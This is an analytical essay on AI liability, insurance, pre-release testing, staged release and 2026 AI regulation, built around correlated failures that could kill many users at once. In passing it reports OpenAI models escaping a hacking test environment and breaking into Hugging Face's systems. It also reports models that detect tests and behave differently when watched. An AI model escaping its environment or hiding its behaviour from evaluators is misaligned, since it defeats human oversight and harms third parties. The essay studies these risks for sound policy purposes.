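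Losing insurance doesn't always make firms less careful. A clinic without cover has its own money at stake, so it may check the AI assistant's advice more thoroughly or stop using it. But the clinic can't repair a flaw in the model, and the exclusion may never have affected the developer, which can.

### Making the developer insure

A firm with few assets has little reason to buy full insurance. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm would spend seven-tenths of the premium on covering losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. The law can therefore make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers.

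If an insurer could cover the whole $10 trillion and see what precautions the developer took, compulsory insurance would work perfectly under pattern B. The fair premium would be $1 billion a year without the $5 control and $100 million with it. The developer would buy the control because it would save $900 million, as it does under pattern A. It would also have to decide whether releasing the assistant was worth paying a premium that covered all the expected harm.

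Full insurance can do harm if the insurer can't see what precautions the developer takes. Suppose a cheaper control costs $50 million a year and makes the flaw ten times rarer. Without insurance, the developer would buy it to save $90 million. With full insurance at a fixed premium, the developer would save nothing by buying it, so it wouldn't. Shavell gives the example of a power company that skips safety inspections or staff training because its insurer can't tell whether they were done.

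Cyber insurance has not been encouraging. According to CSIS, the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and did little to enforce better security. Insurers also paid ransoms, which may have financed further attacks.

Nobody sells $10 trillion of cover. If the law required only the $300 million that OpenAI reportedly has, the fair premium for pattern B's flaw would be $30,000 a year. An insurer with so little at stake wouldn't spend millions testing the assistant. It might test for the smaller failures it expects to pay for, but those tests would find the flaw only by luck.

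Shavell considers several other remedies. The law could require developers to own enough to pay for the harm they might cause, but a minimum of $10 trillion would shut down every developer, including those whose products do far more good than harm. It could make parent companies or shareholders pay, which would help when a rich company operates through a poor subsidiary. It could also threaten managers with prison, but this might not change their behavior much, because a manager who stays for ten years has only about a 1-in-1,000 chance of being in charge when pattern B's flaw appears.

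### Punitive damages for near misses

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil wants to fix liability law and make it the main way of governing AI. His *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) replies to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until there is proper regulation. His wider proposal, as the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* summarises it, combines strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

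Punitive damages are awarded on top of compensation for the victim's loss. Weil accepts that no court can collect them after a catastrophe, so he would add them to awards for smaller accidents that are linked to the larger danger and that the developer can pay for. The aim, according to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is for developers to expect to pay roughly the cost of the harm they expect to cause.

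Under pattern B, the developer does not pay for $900 million of the expected harm each year. Suppose the kind of carelessness that could let the fatal flaw through also causes ten small failures a year, each doing $1 million of harm. A court could add $90 million to the damages for each small failure, so that the developer would expect to pay for the full risk of disaster. If the $5 control prevented nine-tenths of the small failures and also made the flaw rarer, adopting it would save the developer $909 million.

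The method would work even if near misses were rare. If one happened only every hundred years, the extra award would have to be $90 billion, which a developer worth $1 trillion could pay. But if there were no near misses before the disaster, courts would have no case in which to award the damages, as Weil acknowledges in a post for LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI. He also accepts that liability can't easily deal with a race between developers, because it wouldn't be fair to make one company pay for the harm its rivals do when they hurry to catch up.

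An incident in July 2026 shows how a near miss might never reach court. OpenAI's models were taking a hacking test with their safeguards switched off when they got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. CSIS reports that they didn't touch customer data. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full record of what the models had done and for $100 million worth of computing power to improve the community's defences, and OpenAI had not agreed. A small loss gives a victim little reason to sue, however alarming the event was. The models were still being tested, so an approval before release or a lawsuit after it would have come too late.

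Developers might also prevent the near misses without preventing the disaster. Suppose a filter costs $100 million a year and removes the small failures but leaves the fatal flaw. It would save the developer $910 million. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would base punitive damages largely on how much the precautions that prevent the smaller harm also reduce the uninsurable risk. This test is right in principle, but a jury would need good evidence about how the two failures are connected.

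A court would also need to know how likely the disaster was. If the flaw's chance of causing it in a given year could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the right addition to each award could range from $9 million to $900 million. Weil's proposal therefore loses one of liability's usual advantages, that a court can wait to see how much harm a product does instead of predicting it.

### The nuclear model

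Governments have sometimes taken on the part of a risk that private insurers refuse. The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 did this for nuclear power, after insurers refused to cover reactors at a price the industry could afford. Each operator carries its own insurance, the whole industry contributes to a second layer after a serious accident, and the government provides a backstop if both run out. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory insurance for AI companies, modelled on the nuclear scheme.

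CSIS describes a version for AI, from a July 2026 report by insurers, AI companies and researchers, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. If the fund held $30 billion, the two layers together would pay about $30,500 to each of the million families in pattern B. The government would have to pay the rest, or the families would not receive it.

A public backstop would make insurance easier to buy and would pay victims sooner than a bankruptcy court, but it could also weaken the incentive to prevent the disaster. The nuclear act limits what operators owe. If a similar law limited the developer's liability to the first $500 million, its expected payment for pattern B would fall from $100 million a year to $50,000. The industry fund might offset some of this, since companies that have to pay for a rival's disaster have a reason to monitor the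 rival.

The government could restore the incentive by charging the developer a yearly premium for its promise. This would work where full private insurance can't, because the developer could pay a premium of about $1 billion, or $100 million with the $5 control, even though it could never pay for the disaster. But to set the premium, officials would have to estimate the chance of the flaw and check that the control was working. Since that is most of a safety regulator's job, they might as well have the power to stop the release.

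Nuclear power doesn't rely on the backstop alone either, since reactors need a licence from the NRC as well as insurance. Reactors are also much easier to insure as a group than AI systems. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, the authorities know where each one is, and an accident happens in one place. A faulty model could cause losses in thousands of businesses that have no regulator in common. Someone would have to decide whether those losses counted as one event and whether it was large enough for the government to pay. CSIS warns that vague wording could lead to years of litigation, and cites the drug company Merck, whose insurers fought a $1.4 billion claim by arguing that a 2017 cyberattack was an act of war.

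### When a rule applies and when someone checks it

Officials who require a control can choose when the rule applies and when to check compliance. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) treats these as separate choices. A rule can restrict how a company trains a system, for instance by banning certain data. It can also apply to the finished system before deployment, or to the results afterwards. Officials can check compliance at the same stage or later.

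Gillis and colleagues see particular promise in rules for the finished system. In their example, a regulator wants to keep a bank that approves loans by algorithm from lending too much to risky borrowers. A rule about training data is rigid, because the regulator has to write it before knowing what the algorithm will be like. A rule about defaults may punish the bank for a recession it didn't cause. A regulator who examines the finished algorithm can judge the bank's own decisions before anyone borrows money. This is rarely possible with human loan officers, because nobody can write down in advance everything they will decide.

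Under pattern A, a rule about results can be enough for a regulator. About a hundred people die each year without the $5 control and about ten with it, so one year is enough to tell whether the control is working. Under pattern B, the results are nearly useless because almost every year passes without a death, whether or not the control is in place. If the flaw does appear, the developer may have been careful but unlucky.

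A regulator could save money by setting a rule for the finished system but checking compliance only after something has gone wrong. That may be sensible under pattern A, where the first deaths would prompt an inspection and the developer could pay a fine. Under pattern B, the inspection would come after a million deaths, when the developer was already bankrupt and couldn't pay. So the rule has to apply before release, and someone has to check compliance then too.

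Gillis and colleagues recognise that these checks can be expensive, since officials may need the training data and enough expertise to understand a complicated system. The checks are also less informative when real use differs from the test. The bank's algorithm might look safe until different people start applying for loans. The assistant's developer releases 50 updates a year, so a check on the first version provides little evidence about the version in use by December.

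## Choosing controls that work on shared failures

Officials who check the assistant before release need a method that can find pattern B's flaw or limit how many people it reaches. Running more of the usual tests may do neither, because most tests are designed for failures that happen separately.

### What a clean test result proves

If n patients have an operation and none suffers a particular complication, its true rate is probably below 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to anyone who reads that a complication rate is zero. For example, a surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a particular complication can claim only that its rate is probably below 3%.

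The rule comes from the chance of seeing no failures in n trials, which is (1 − p)^n if each trial fails independently with probability p. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n. If p were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%, which is what statisticians mean by 95% confidence that p is below 3/n.

Under pattern A, three million trials without a failure would therefore support the claim that a user's yearly risk is below one in a million. But each trial has to represent a year of one person's use. If a typical user asks 1,000 questions a year, the developer needs about three billion test questions.

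Under pattern B, even three billion questions may prove almost nothing. The rule stated in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) is for independent trials, but questions put to one version of the assistant under the same conditions all repeat a single trial. If those conditions don't trigger the flaw, the assistant passes every question. The flaw has a 1-in-10,000 chance of appearing in a year of deployment, so a whole year counts as one trial. It would take about 30,000 years without the flaw appearing to show that the chance is no higher than that.

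Testers can get extra samples of a system's behavior by changing the test conditions, for instance by simulating a power cut, a later date or a surge of worried users. Nobody knows how many such changes would reveal as much as a year of real use.

A hidden common cause can also invalidate a calculation that combines several tests. Developers often split a dangerous task into steps and test whether an AI agent can do each one. Suppose an agent succeeds at each of two steps 1% of the time. If the successes are independent, the agent completes both steps on the first try one time in 10,000. But if some hidden condition, present 1% of the time, makes both steps succeed, the agent completes the task one time in 100. Testing the steps separately would give the same results in both cases. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to show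 why its guarantees need a limit on the agent's success rate in every situation, not just on average.

They also show that a clean record is weaker evidence of safety if an agent keeps its progress when it fails. Suppose an agent fails ten times at each of four steps in a task. If every failure sends it back to the start, this record is enough to certify that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports that 1% limit for only 10 attempts. A developer could therefore lower this risk by wiping an agent's work after each failed attempt.

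### Searching for the flaw

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result, meaning a test that finds no harmful answers, should change our minds. Suppose harmful answers occur either once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. A clean run of 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench test set, is 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it hardly helps us choose between them. If the higher rate is still twice the lower but is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts can't halve the odds that the higher rate is the true one.

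A search designed to expose a flaw can be much more informative than ordinary prompts. In one of Kaur's examples, a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to get the same evidence. If the red team also broke 90% of safe models, its failure to break a model would provide no evidence.

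This is encouraging for pattern B, because the regulator only has to catch the flaw when it's there, not prove that it's rare. A search that finds the flaw nine times in ten cuts the expected deaths from 100 to 10, as the $5 control does. The regulator can check the search by secretly planting flaws in test versions. If it plants 30 and the searchers find them all, the rule of three puts their miss rate below about 10%.

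Real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, and false alarms could be expensive. If one version in 10,000 has the flaw and the search wrongly fails 10% of sound versions, about 1,100 sound versions will fail for every flawed one that does, and someone has to investigate them all. If a model behaves well only during tests, every test could also make it look safer than it is. Some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

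### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

A prompt that has produced a safe answer may still have a small chance of producing a dangerous one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small chances to predict failures nobody has seen yet. They measure the chance p for each test prompt, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. They then convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p). The highest scores tend to lie near a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. Extending a line fitted to the top ten gives an estimate of the worst prompt's score in a much larger set.

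Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across a wider range of settings, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Low forecasts are the dangerous ones because they make a model look safer than it is. The method can also estimate the combined risk from many prompts that are each very unlikely to cause harm. For example, a million prompts that each have a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous answer have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

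Such forecasts are most useful for pattern A, where the harm comes from rare answers to ordinary questions. Even there, the assistant's users would ask 100 billion questions a year, but Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only for sets up to about a thousand times larger than the test. They also assumed that the test prompts were typical of later ones. An attacker or a heatwave would change what people ask, and pattern B's flaw may depend on such a change.

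Two papers have similar limitations. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses 30% of a set of 7,725 prompts to predict the worst of the other 70%. The set contains only 309 different questions, each worded in 25 ways, which is far less variety than millions of users would produce. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the chance of a failure unlike any that testers have found so far. The bound does not depend on how much harm a failure does, so one that wastes a minute counts the same as one that kills a million people.

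### Certifying a failure rate

Aviation regulators set a maximum failure rate for each important function of an aircraft. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want governments to do the same for AI. A public authority would set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which it applies. The developer would then test randomly varied inputs within that range and calculate an upper limit on the true rate. The system would pass if this limit were low enough, and the developer would repeat the test after any important update.

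Their example is a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. Testers add simulated glare, scratches on the lens or electronic noise to its pictures, and measure how close the system comes to missing the pedestrian. The target is one failure in a billion hours. To allow for sampling error, Levy and Perl use a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. If the allowance for error is one in a billion and the confidence is 99%, the formula requires

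n = ln(100) / (2 × 0.000000001²)

or about 2.3 billion billion samples. They acknowledge that the formula is conservative and may reject systems that are safe enough.

The method also has a problem with language models. It assumes that certain confidence scores follow a normal distribution, but they often don't when testers add typing errors to a model's prompts. The estimates can still be close, but in one check the larger error was 0.17 percentage points, which is 1,700 times the assistant's total yearly risk of one in a million.

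More importantly, the certificate limits an average. Patterns A and B have the same average, so both could get the same certificate. The most useful part of the proposal may be its first step, which requires an authority to state publicly how much risk it accepts. The authority could also set a limit on how many people one failure may reach.

Perl also co-wrote a more pessimistic paper, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025), which argues that results on tested cases don't carry over to untested ones unless we have a theory that connects them. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h will probably protect them at 30, because we understand the forces involved. We have no comparable theory of a language model. In the paper's example, a talking toy passes a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests, but only because every dangerous request in the test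 contains the word "help". It then tells a child how to build a bomb when the child asks without using that word.

The argument is too strong if it implies that we can learn nothing about new cases from tests. A pollster can use a random sample to estimate how a country will vote, without a theory of why people vote as they do. Testers can likewise estimate how often the assistant fails in ordinary use by testing it on a random sample of ordinary cases. But such a sample covers only the conditions it came from. Shared failures often begin with a change in conditions, such as an update, an attack or a power cut, so the objection is much more serious for pattern B than for pattern A.

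Stanovsky and colleagues would require a person to approve every high-risk decision. That may work for a hospital's diagnostic software, but not for an assistant with 100 million users. The people approving decisions can also become a shared weakness, as Waymo's remote staff did when too many cars sent help requests at once.

### Launching to 1% of users

A staged release can limit the damage from a flaw that every test has missed. Suppose the developer first gives the assistant to 1% of its users, and pattern B's flaw, if present, has an 80% chance of showing up in this group. If it shows up, the developer withdraws the assistant before anyone else gets it.

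| Group | People | Yearly risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early users | 1 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Later users | 99 million | 1 in 5,000,000 | 19.8 |

Staging the release cuts expected deaths from 100 to about 21 a year. That reduction is worth $792 million a year, or $7.92 per user, so staging may well be better value than the $12 control. The chance of a million deaths falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000. If the flaw shows in the early group, it kills about 10,000 people rather than a million. At $10 million per death, the developer would owe $100 billion, which a company worth $1 trillion can pay. The threat of being sued therefore works much better during the trial than it would after a full launch.

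Under pattern A, a year's trial with a million people would teach the developer almost nothing. It would produce one death on average and often none, and either result would be unsurprising even if the true risk were half or twice as high. Under pattern C, expected deaths again fall to about 21 if the flaw shows 80% of the time, but when it shows, all one million early users die.

More generally, if a share f of users goes first and the flaw shows there with probability s, the expected deaths under pattern B are

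100 × [f + (1 − f)(1 − s)]

A larger trial exposes more people to any flaw, so it isn't always safer. Expanding a trial from 1% to 10% of users saves lives only if it raises the chance of noticing the flaw from 80% to more than 88%.

Staging is also worth less to a developer that already has good tests. If the $5 control has cut the expected deaths to 10, staging cuts them to about 2, which is worth only 79 cents per user. It is worth even less if flaws that escape the tests are also harder to notice in a trial. The flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, got through both its tests and a trial.

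### When a trial misses the flaw

Some failures happen only when the assistant has its full number of users. One percent of them can't overwhelm a country's hospitals, and agents that copy one another's mistakes may do little harm until there are thousands of them. Other flaws wait for a trigger, such as a particular date. An attacker who finds a weakness during the trial has a strong reason to hide it until the whole population is using the assistant. In all these cases s may be close to zero, which would leave about 100 expected deaths, and the successful trial makes everyone overconfident.

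The developer can reduce some of these gaps by simulating the load from 100 million users, moving the clock forward and paying a red team to attack the trial version. It should also choose early users who resemble the rest, since healthy young volunteers won't reveal a fault that affects people who take several medicines.

Each of the assistant's 50 yearly updates needs its own trial, because the flaw can arrive in any update that skips one. If trials run one at a time, each can last about a week. Urgent security fixes are a difficult exception, because every day of delay gives attackers another day to exploit the weakness. For those fixes, a trial of a few hours with a small group may be the best compromise.

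### What the early users are owed

Early users keep the full one-in-a-million risk, while later users face a fifth of it. If the developer chooses the early group by lottery, everyone's prospects still improve. Each user has a 1% chance of going first, so each user's risk before the draw is about 1 in 4.8 million. Someone who judges the trial by each person's prospects can therefore defend it to every user.

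After the draw, early users are no better or worse off than if the developer had released the assistant to everybody, but their exposure gives each later user $8 worth of safety. Paying every early user $8 would make the benefits equal and cost $8 million, or about 8 cents for each later user. At that price, it's hard to see a reason not to pay. An advance payment doesn't settle what the developer owes the family of someone who dies, so the developer should also have enough money or insurance to pay full damages.

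Taking turns would be fairer than always using the same people. If a different 1% tried each of the year's 50 updates, half of all users would go first once. The developer should also tell early users what they are trying and let them leave. People with a lot to gain could ask to join, including a patient whose disease only a new diagnostic tool can find. None of this helps people who never use the product, such as pedestrians near a driverless car. They can't leave the trial, so they have a stronger claim to safety tests before it begins.

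### How quickly to widen access

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a limited trial is often the best policy. The developer is more optimistic than the regulator about the harm its product will do, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic it is. A tax on harm then fails, because an optimistic developer expects to pay very little and releases the product too widely. If the regulator adjusts the tax to what developers say they believe, developers will pretend to be pessimists to pay less.

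The regulator does better by controlling the number of users. It allows a full release immediately if the expected harm is smaller than the benefit. Otherwise it limits the number of early users in a trial, then approves or withdraws the product based on what the trial reveals. The limit is higher when the information is more valuable, and lower when each extra early user adds more expected harm. This policy still works when the developer couldn't pay for the damage from a disaster. But if nobody can reverse a release, a trial has no value in the model, and the regulator should either allow the product or forbid it.

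Guerreiro and colleagues measure success in their model by the regulator's own beliefs, which favours the regulator. A real regulator may be too pessimistic and block products that would have done more good than harm.

In the model, m early users reveal the product's effects with probability (m/κ)^α, where κ is the number needed to be certain. If certainty requires all 100 million users, α must be about 0.05 for a trial on 1% of them to reveal the flaw 80% of the time, as the staging example assumes. If α were 0.5, the same trial would reveal the flaw only 10% of the time, and about 90 expected deaths would remain. The case for staging depends heavily on α, which nobody has measured for AI.

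Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, is less hopeful about small trials. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering harm equals the share of people who use the product, so a 1% launch would find a flaw only 1% of the time. This can make fast adoption the best policy. Suppose a product is worth 1 in each of two periods, does damage of 5 per period if it is harmful, and has a probability μ of being harmful. Benefits in the second period count for 0.9 as much. If society adopts it fully and abandons it on discovering harm, the expected value is

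1 − 5μ + 0.9(1 − μ)

which is positive when μ is below about 32%. Without the chance to learn and stop, adoption would be worthwhile only below 20%. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption at the start is best only below about 12%, and at 20% it would be best to begin with half.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) recommends much slower adoption because it assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In its main example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will eventually occur, after 20 years on average. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely, and after 40 such years the probability that one is still to come is about 3%. If half of the industries that adopt the technology can't abandon it after a disaster, full adoption should take about 40 years. It should take almost 60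 if the technology improves faster, because in the model a more capable technology also does more damage, and a fast-growing benefit loses less of its total value through delay.

Neither assumption about learning fits pattern B. Fast adoption is a reasonable way to learn about pattern A, where the first deaths are a warning and the developer can correct faults one by one. In pattern B, society would learn about the flaw when a million people died, too late to save them by abandoning the product. The flaw appears once in 10,000 years on average, so 40 years without a failure are very weak evidence that the flaw is absent. A delay therefore helps only if somebody uses it to search for the flaw.

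Acemoglu and Lensman also suggest keeping a technology out of the most dangerous industries until people know more about it. The assistant could help with letters and homework for a year before it gave advice on drug doses. The delay would prevent deaths during that year even if people learned nothing from the trial. Gans has some sympathy with such caution, and in Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small experiments instead of a pause.

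### Using several different models

Suppose ten different models each serve 10 million of the assistant's users, and each has its own flaw with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 1% of its users. Each user's yearly risk is still one in a million, and the expected deaths are still 100 a year. But a failure now kills 100,000 people instead of a million, and one happens about every 1,000 years instead of every 10,000. A regulator who is especially worried about the largest disasters would want this change, provided that the flaws are independent. A faulty model would also be easier to withdraw if people could switch to one of the other nine.

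Using a second model to check the first one's answers lowers each user's risk. If the checker catches 90% of fatal answers, expected deaths fall from 100 to 10. But even a rival company's model may share half of the first model's blind spots, in which case at least 50 expected deaths remain.

The same reasoning applies to safeguards such as filters and human reviewers. Three safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous answers will together miss one in 1,000 if they fail independently, but one in ten if they always fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) therefore recommends that researchers often prioritize safeguards that fail in different ways, even if each is less reliable. If a filter misses 10% of dangerous answers, adding an independent one that misses 30% reduces the total to 3%. Adding one that misses the same 10% as the first would leave the total at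 10%.

### Stopping a failure that has begun

In one version of pattern B, a fatal update reaches half of all users before the developer can withdraw it. Stopping it at 5% of users would reduce the death toll from a million to 100,000, and expected deaths from 100 to 10. The developer could do this by releasing updates more slowly, detecting problems sooner, or both. A quick response doesn't help if the update spreads even faster, as CrowdStrike's faulty file did.

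To stop a failure quickly, someone has to be watching, with the authority to act at once and an earlier version ready to restore. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest chance of a dangerous answer among real prompts, which could give a warning before any harm occurs. Levy and Perl want a system to switch to a safe fallback when conditions move outside the range in which it passed testing. A driverless car might pull over, and the assistant might stop giving advice on drug doses while still answering other questions. A partial stop like this also does less harm to people who depend on the service.

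A stop button can't help if the flaw harms every user in the same minute. The developer also can't withdraw copies that people have downloaded and run on their own computers. If the developer intends to make a model downloadable, the earlier checks have to be stricter, because releasing it is close to the irreversible case in the economic models.

### Resilience instead of limits on release

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should rely mainly on resilience, preparing in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They especially criticize policies that restrict who may have powerful AI. Such restrictions are hard to enforce as the technology gets cheaper, and they leave society dependent on a few companies, so that one weakness can affect everybody.

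Narayanan and Kapoor add that a model often lacks the information to identify a dangerous request. An email that persuades someone to click a link could be an advertisement or part of a fraud. Email filters and banks have more information about how people use the message, so they can often stop the fraud more easily. They can also stop frauds that don't involve AI.

Resilience has the same advantage against pattern B. If emergency stocks and extra hospital capacity would save half of the flaw's victims, they are worth $5 a year to each of the assistant's users. They would also help in an earthquake, and they don't require anyone to predict which update will be faulty.

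One reply is that some disasters are too large or too fast for preparation to help. No hospital system could treat 100 million people at once, so preparation does not help users under pattern C. Building hospitals and replacing vulnerable software also takes years, while a developer can release a new model worldwide in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this is a reason to start early, but limits on release can delay the risk until the preparations are ready.

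Another reply is that the critics' strongest objections are to limits on who may have the technology. A staged release that ends with everyone having access doesn't concentrate power the way those limits do. It could even count as resilience, since it is designed on the assumption that some flaws will get through and limits the damage they do.

But testing can drive out small companies. If a required test costs $50 million a year, it costs 50 cents per user for the assistant and $50 per user for a rival with a million customers. The rival may give up and its customers may move to the assistant, so a shared failure would harm more people. A regulator could reduce this effect by requiring more tests as the number of users grows. This would also match the testing to the danger, because a flaw in a product with 10,000 users can kill at most 10,000 of them.

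### The controls under each pattern

The figures are expected deaths among the assistant's users in a year, starting from 100. They rely on the assumptions in the examples.

| Control | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test questions, with no failures | Can show that the risk is low, but needs about three billion questions | Almost no evidence | Almost no evidence |
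| A search that finds 90% of fatal faults | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Launch to 1% of users, with an 80% chance of noticing a shared flaw | About 100 | About 21 | About 21 |
| Ten models with independent flaws | 100 | 100, but one flaw kills 100,000 instead of 1 million | 100, but one flaw kills 10 million instead of 100 million |
| Withdrawal before a bad update reaches more than a tenth of its usual number of users | About 100 | 10 | 10 if the flaw spreads gradually, 100 if it strikes everyone at once |
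| Emergency capacity that saves half of pattern B's victims | About 100, since hospitals already have room | 50 | About 100 |

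## Judging the rules and proposals of 2026

Developers could adopt most of these controls voluntarily, but under pattern B the threat of being sued gives them too little reason to. Whether anything else makes them do it depends on the law, which in December 2026 differs between Europe, a few American states and the US federal government. Four questions make it easier to compare the existing rules with the proposals for stronger ones:

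- Do they count the harm to one person, or the harm from one event?
- Do they apply before release?
- Do they limit how many people a new system can reach at once?
- Can anyone stop a release?

### Europe's definition of systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. The strictest of these rules apply to models with systemic risk. Article 3 defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, rights or society that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". This chain runs from the model's developer through the companies that build on it to the public, so a fault in one model might reach both a hospital's software and a bank's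 chatbot.

This definition is close to the idea of a shared failure, but it sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the harm to happen in one event. Under pattern A, the assistant kills about a hundred users a year, one at a time, and a regulator could argue that this too is an effect of its reach. The definition also covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. Much weaker models also give wrong drug doses, so a fatal dosing error might not qualify, however many people it killed.

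The EU presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission can also designate a smaller model, partly based on its reach. It presumes that reach is high if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to the model. None of the American laws or proposals below uses the number of users in this way.

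Developers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. A developer can show that it complies by following a code of practice, which normally requires it to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time of release. The code lists staged access among the possible safeguards, but doesn't limit how many people may get a new model on its first day.

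The AI Office doesn't approve models in advance. If a serious risk is discovered, the Commission can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue for refusing. If the imaginary assistant's developer has yearly revenue of $50 billion, the fine could be as much as $1.5 billion, three times the yearly cost of the $5 control. Unlike damages for a disaster, a fine can be imposed before anyone has died and while the developer can still pay.

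### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Separate deaths like those in pattern A never reach that threshold. British safety regulators also start at 50 deaths, but unlike California's definition, their figure includes how often such an accident may happen.

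The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. If Pattern B's flaw is simply an update that gives bad medical advice, it probably fits none of these. California's rule measures harm in the way that a worry about shared failures requires, but it leaves out ordinary mistakes, even one that kills a million people.

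It is also unclear what counts as a single incident. If 60 criminals use the same trick to get past a model's safeguards and each kills one person, a court could count one incident or 60.

The act covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and its main requirements apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, but they don't need anyone's permission to release it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If the assistant's developer promised the $5 control in its framework and then skipped it, it would save $500 million a year, so the state would have to prove 500 violations a year to cancel out the saving.

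In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the act as a way to collect evidence. Companies design their own precautions and disclose them, officials check the claims, and later laws can build on the findings. They also want California to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. This matters especially for shared failures, because near misses are almost the only evidence about them before a disaster. Yet most of the incidents developers must report under SB 53 involve death or injury.

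New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and would have forbidden large developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amended act drops the ban and largely follows California's, including its threshold of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

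### Federal testing by agreement

The US federal government tests models only if their developers agree. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often hand over versions with the safeguards weakened or removed. Testers can then see what every copy of a model might do if an attacker got around its safeguards. But the tests are about national security, so they don't check for errors such as wrong drug doses.

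President Trump ordered a second voluntary scheme on 2 June. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the head of the National Security Agency decide which models are powerful enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and officials help choose those partners. Stanciuc reports that officials finished the framework by its August deadline.

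This is a kind of staged release. It is a sensible defence against attackers, because people who run critical infrastructure can repair weaknesses before the public has the model, but it would do little to reveal a fault that appears only in ordinary use. The order also states that it doesn't authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

A third voluntary arrangement followed on 29 September, when Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by independent board members. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord contains no penalties, no supervising agency and no detailed standards for what the auditor must test. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards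 by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

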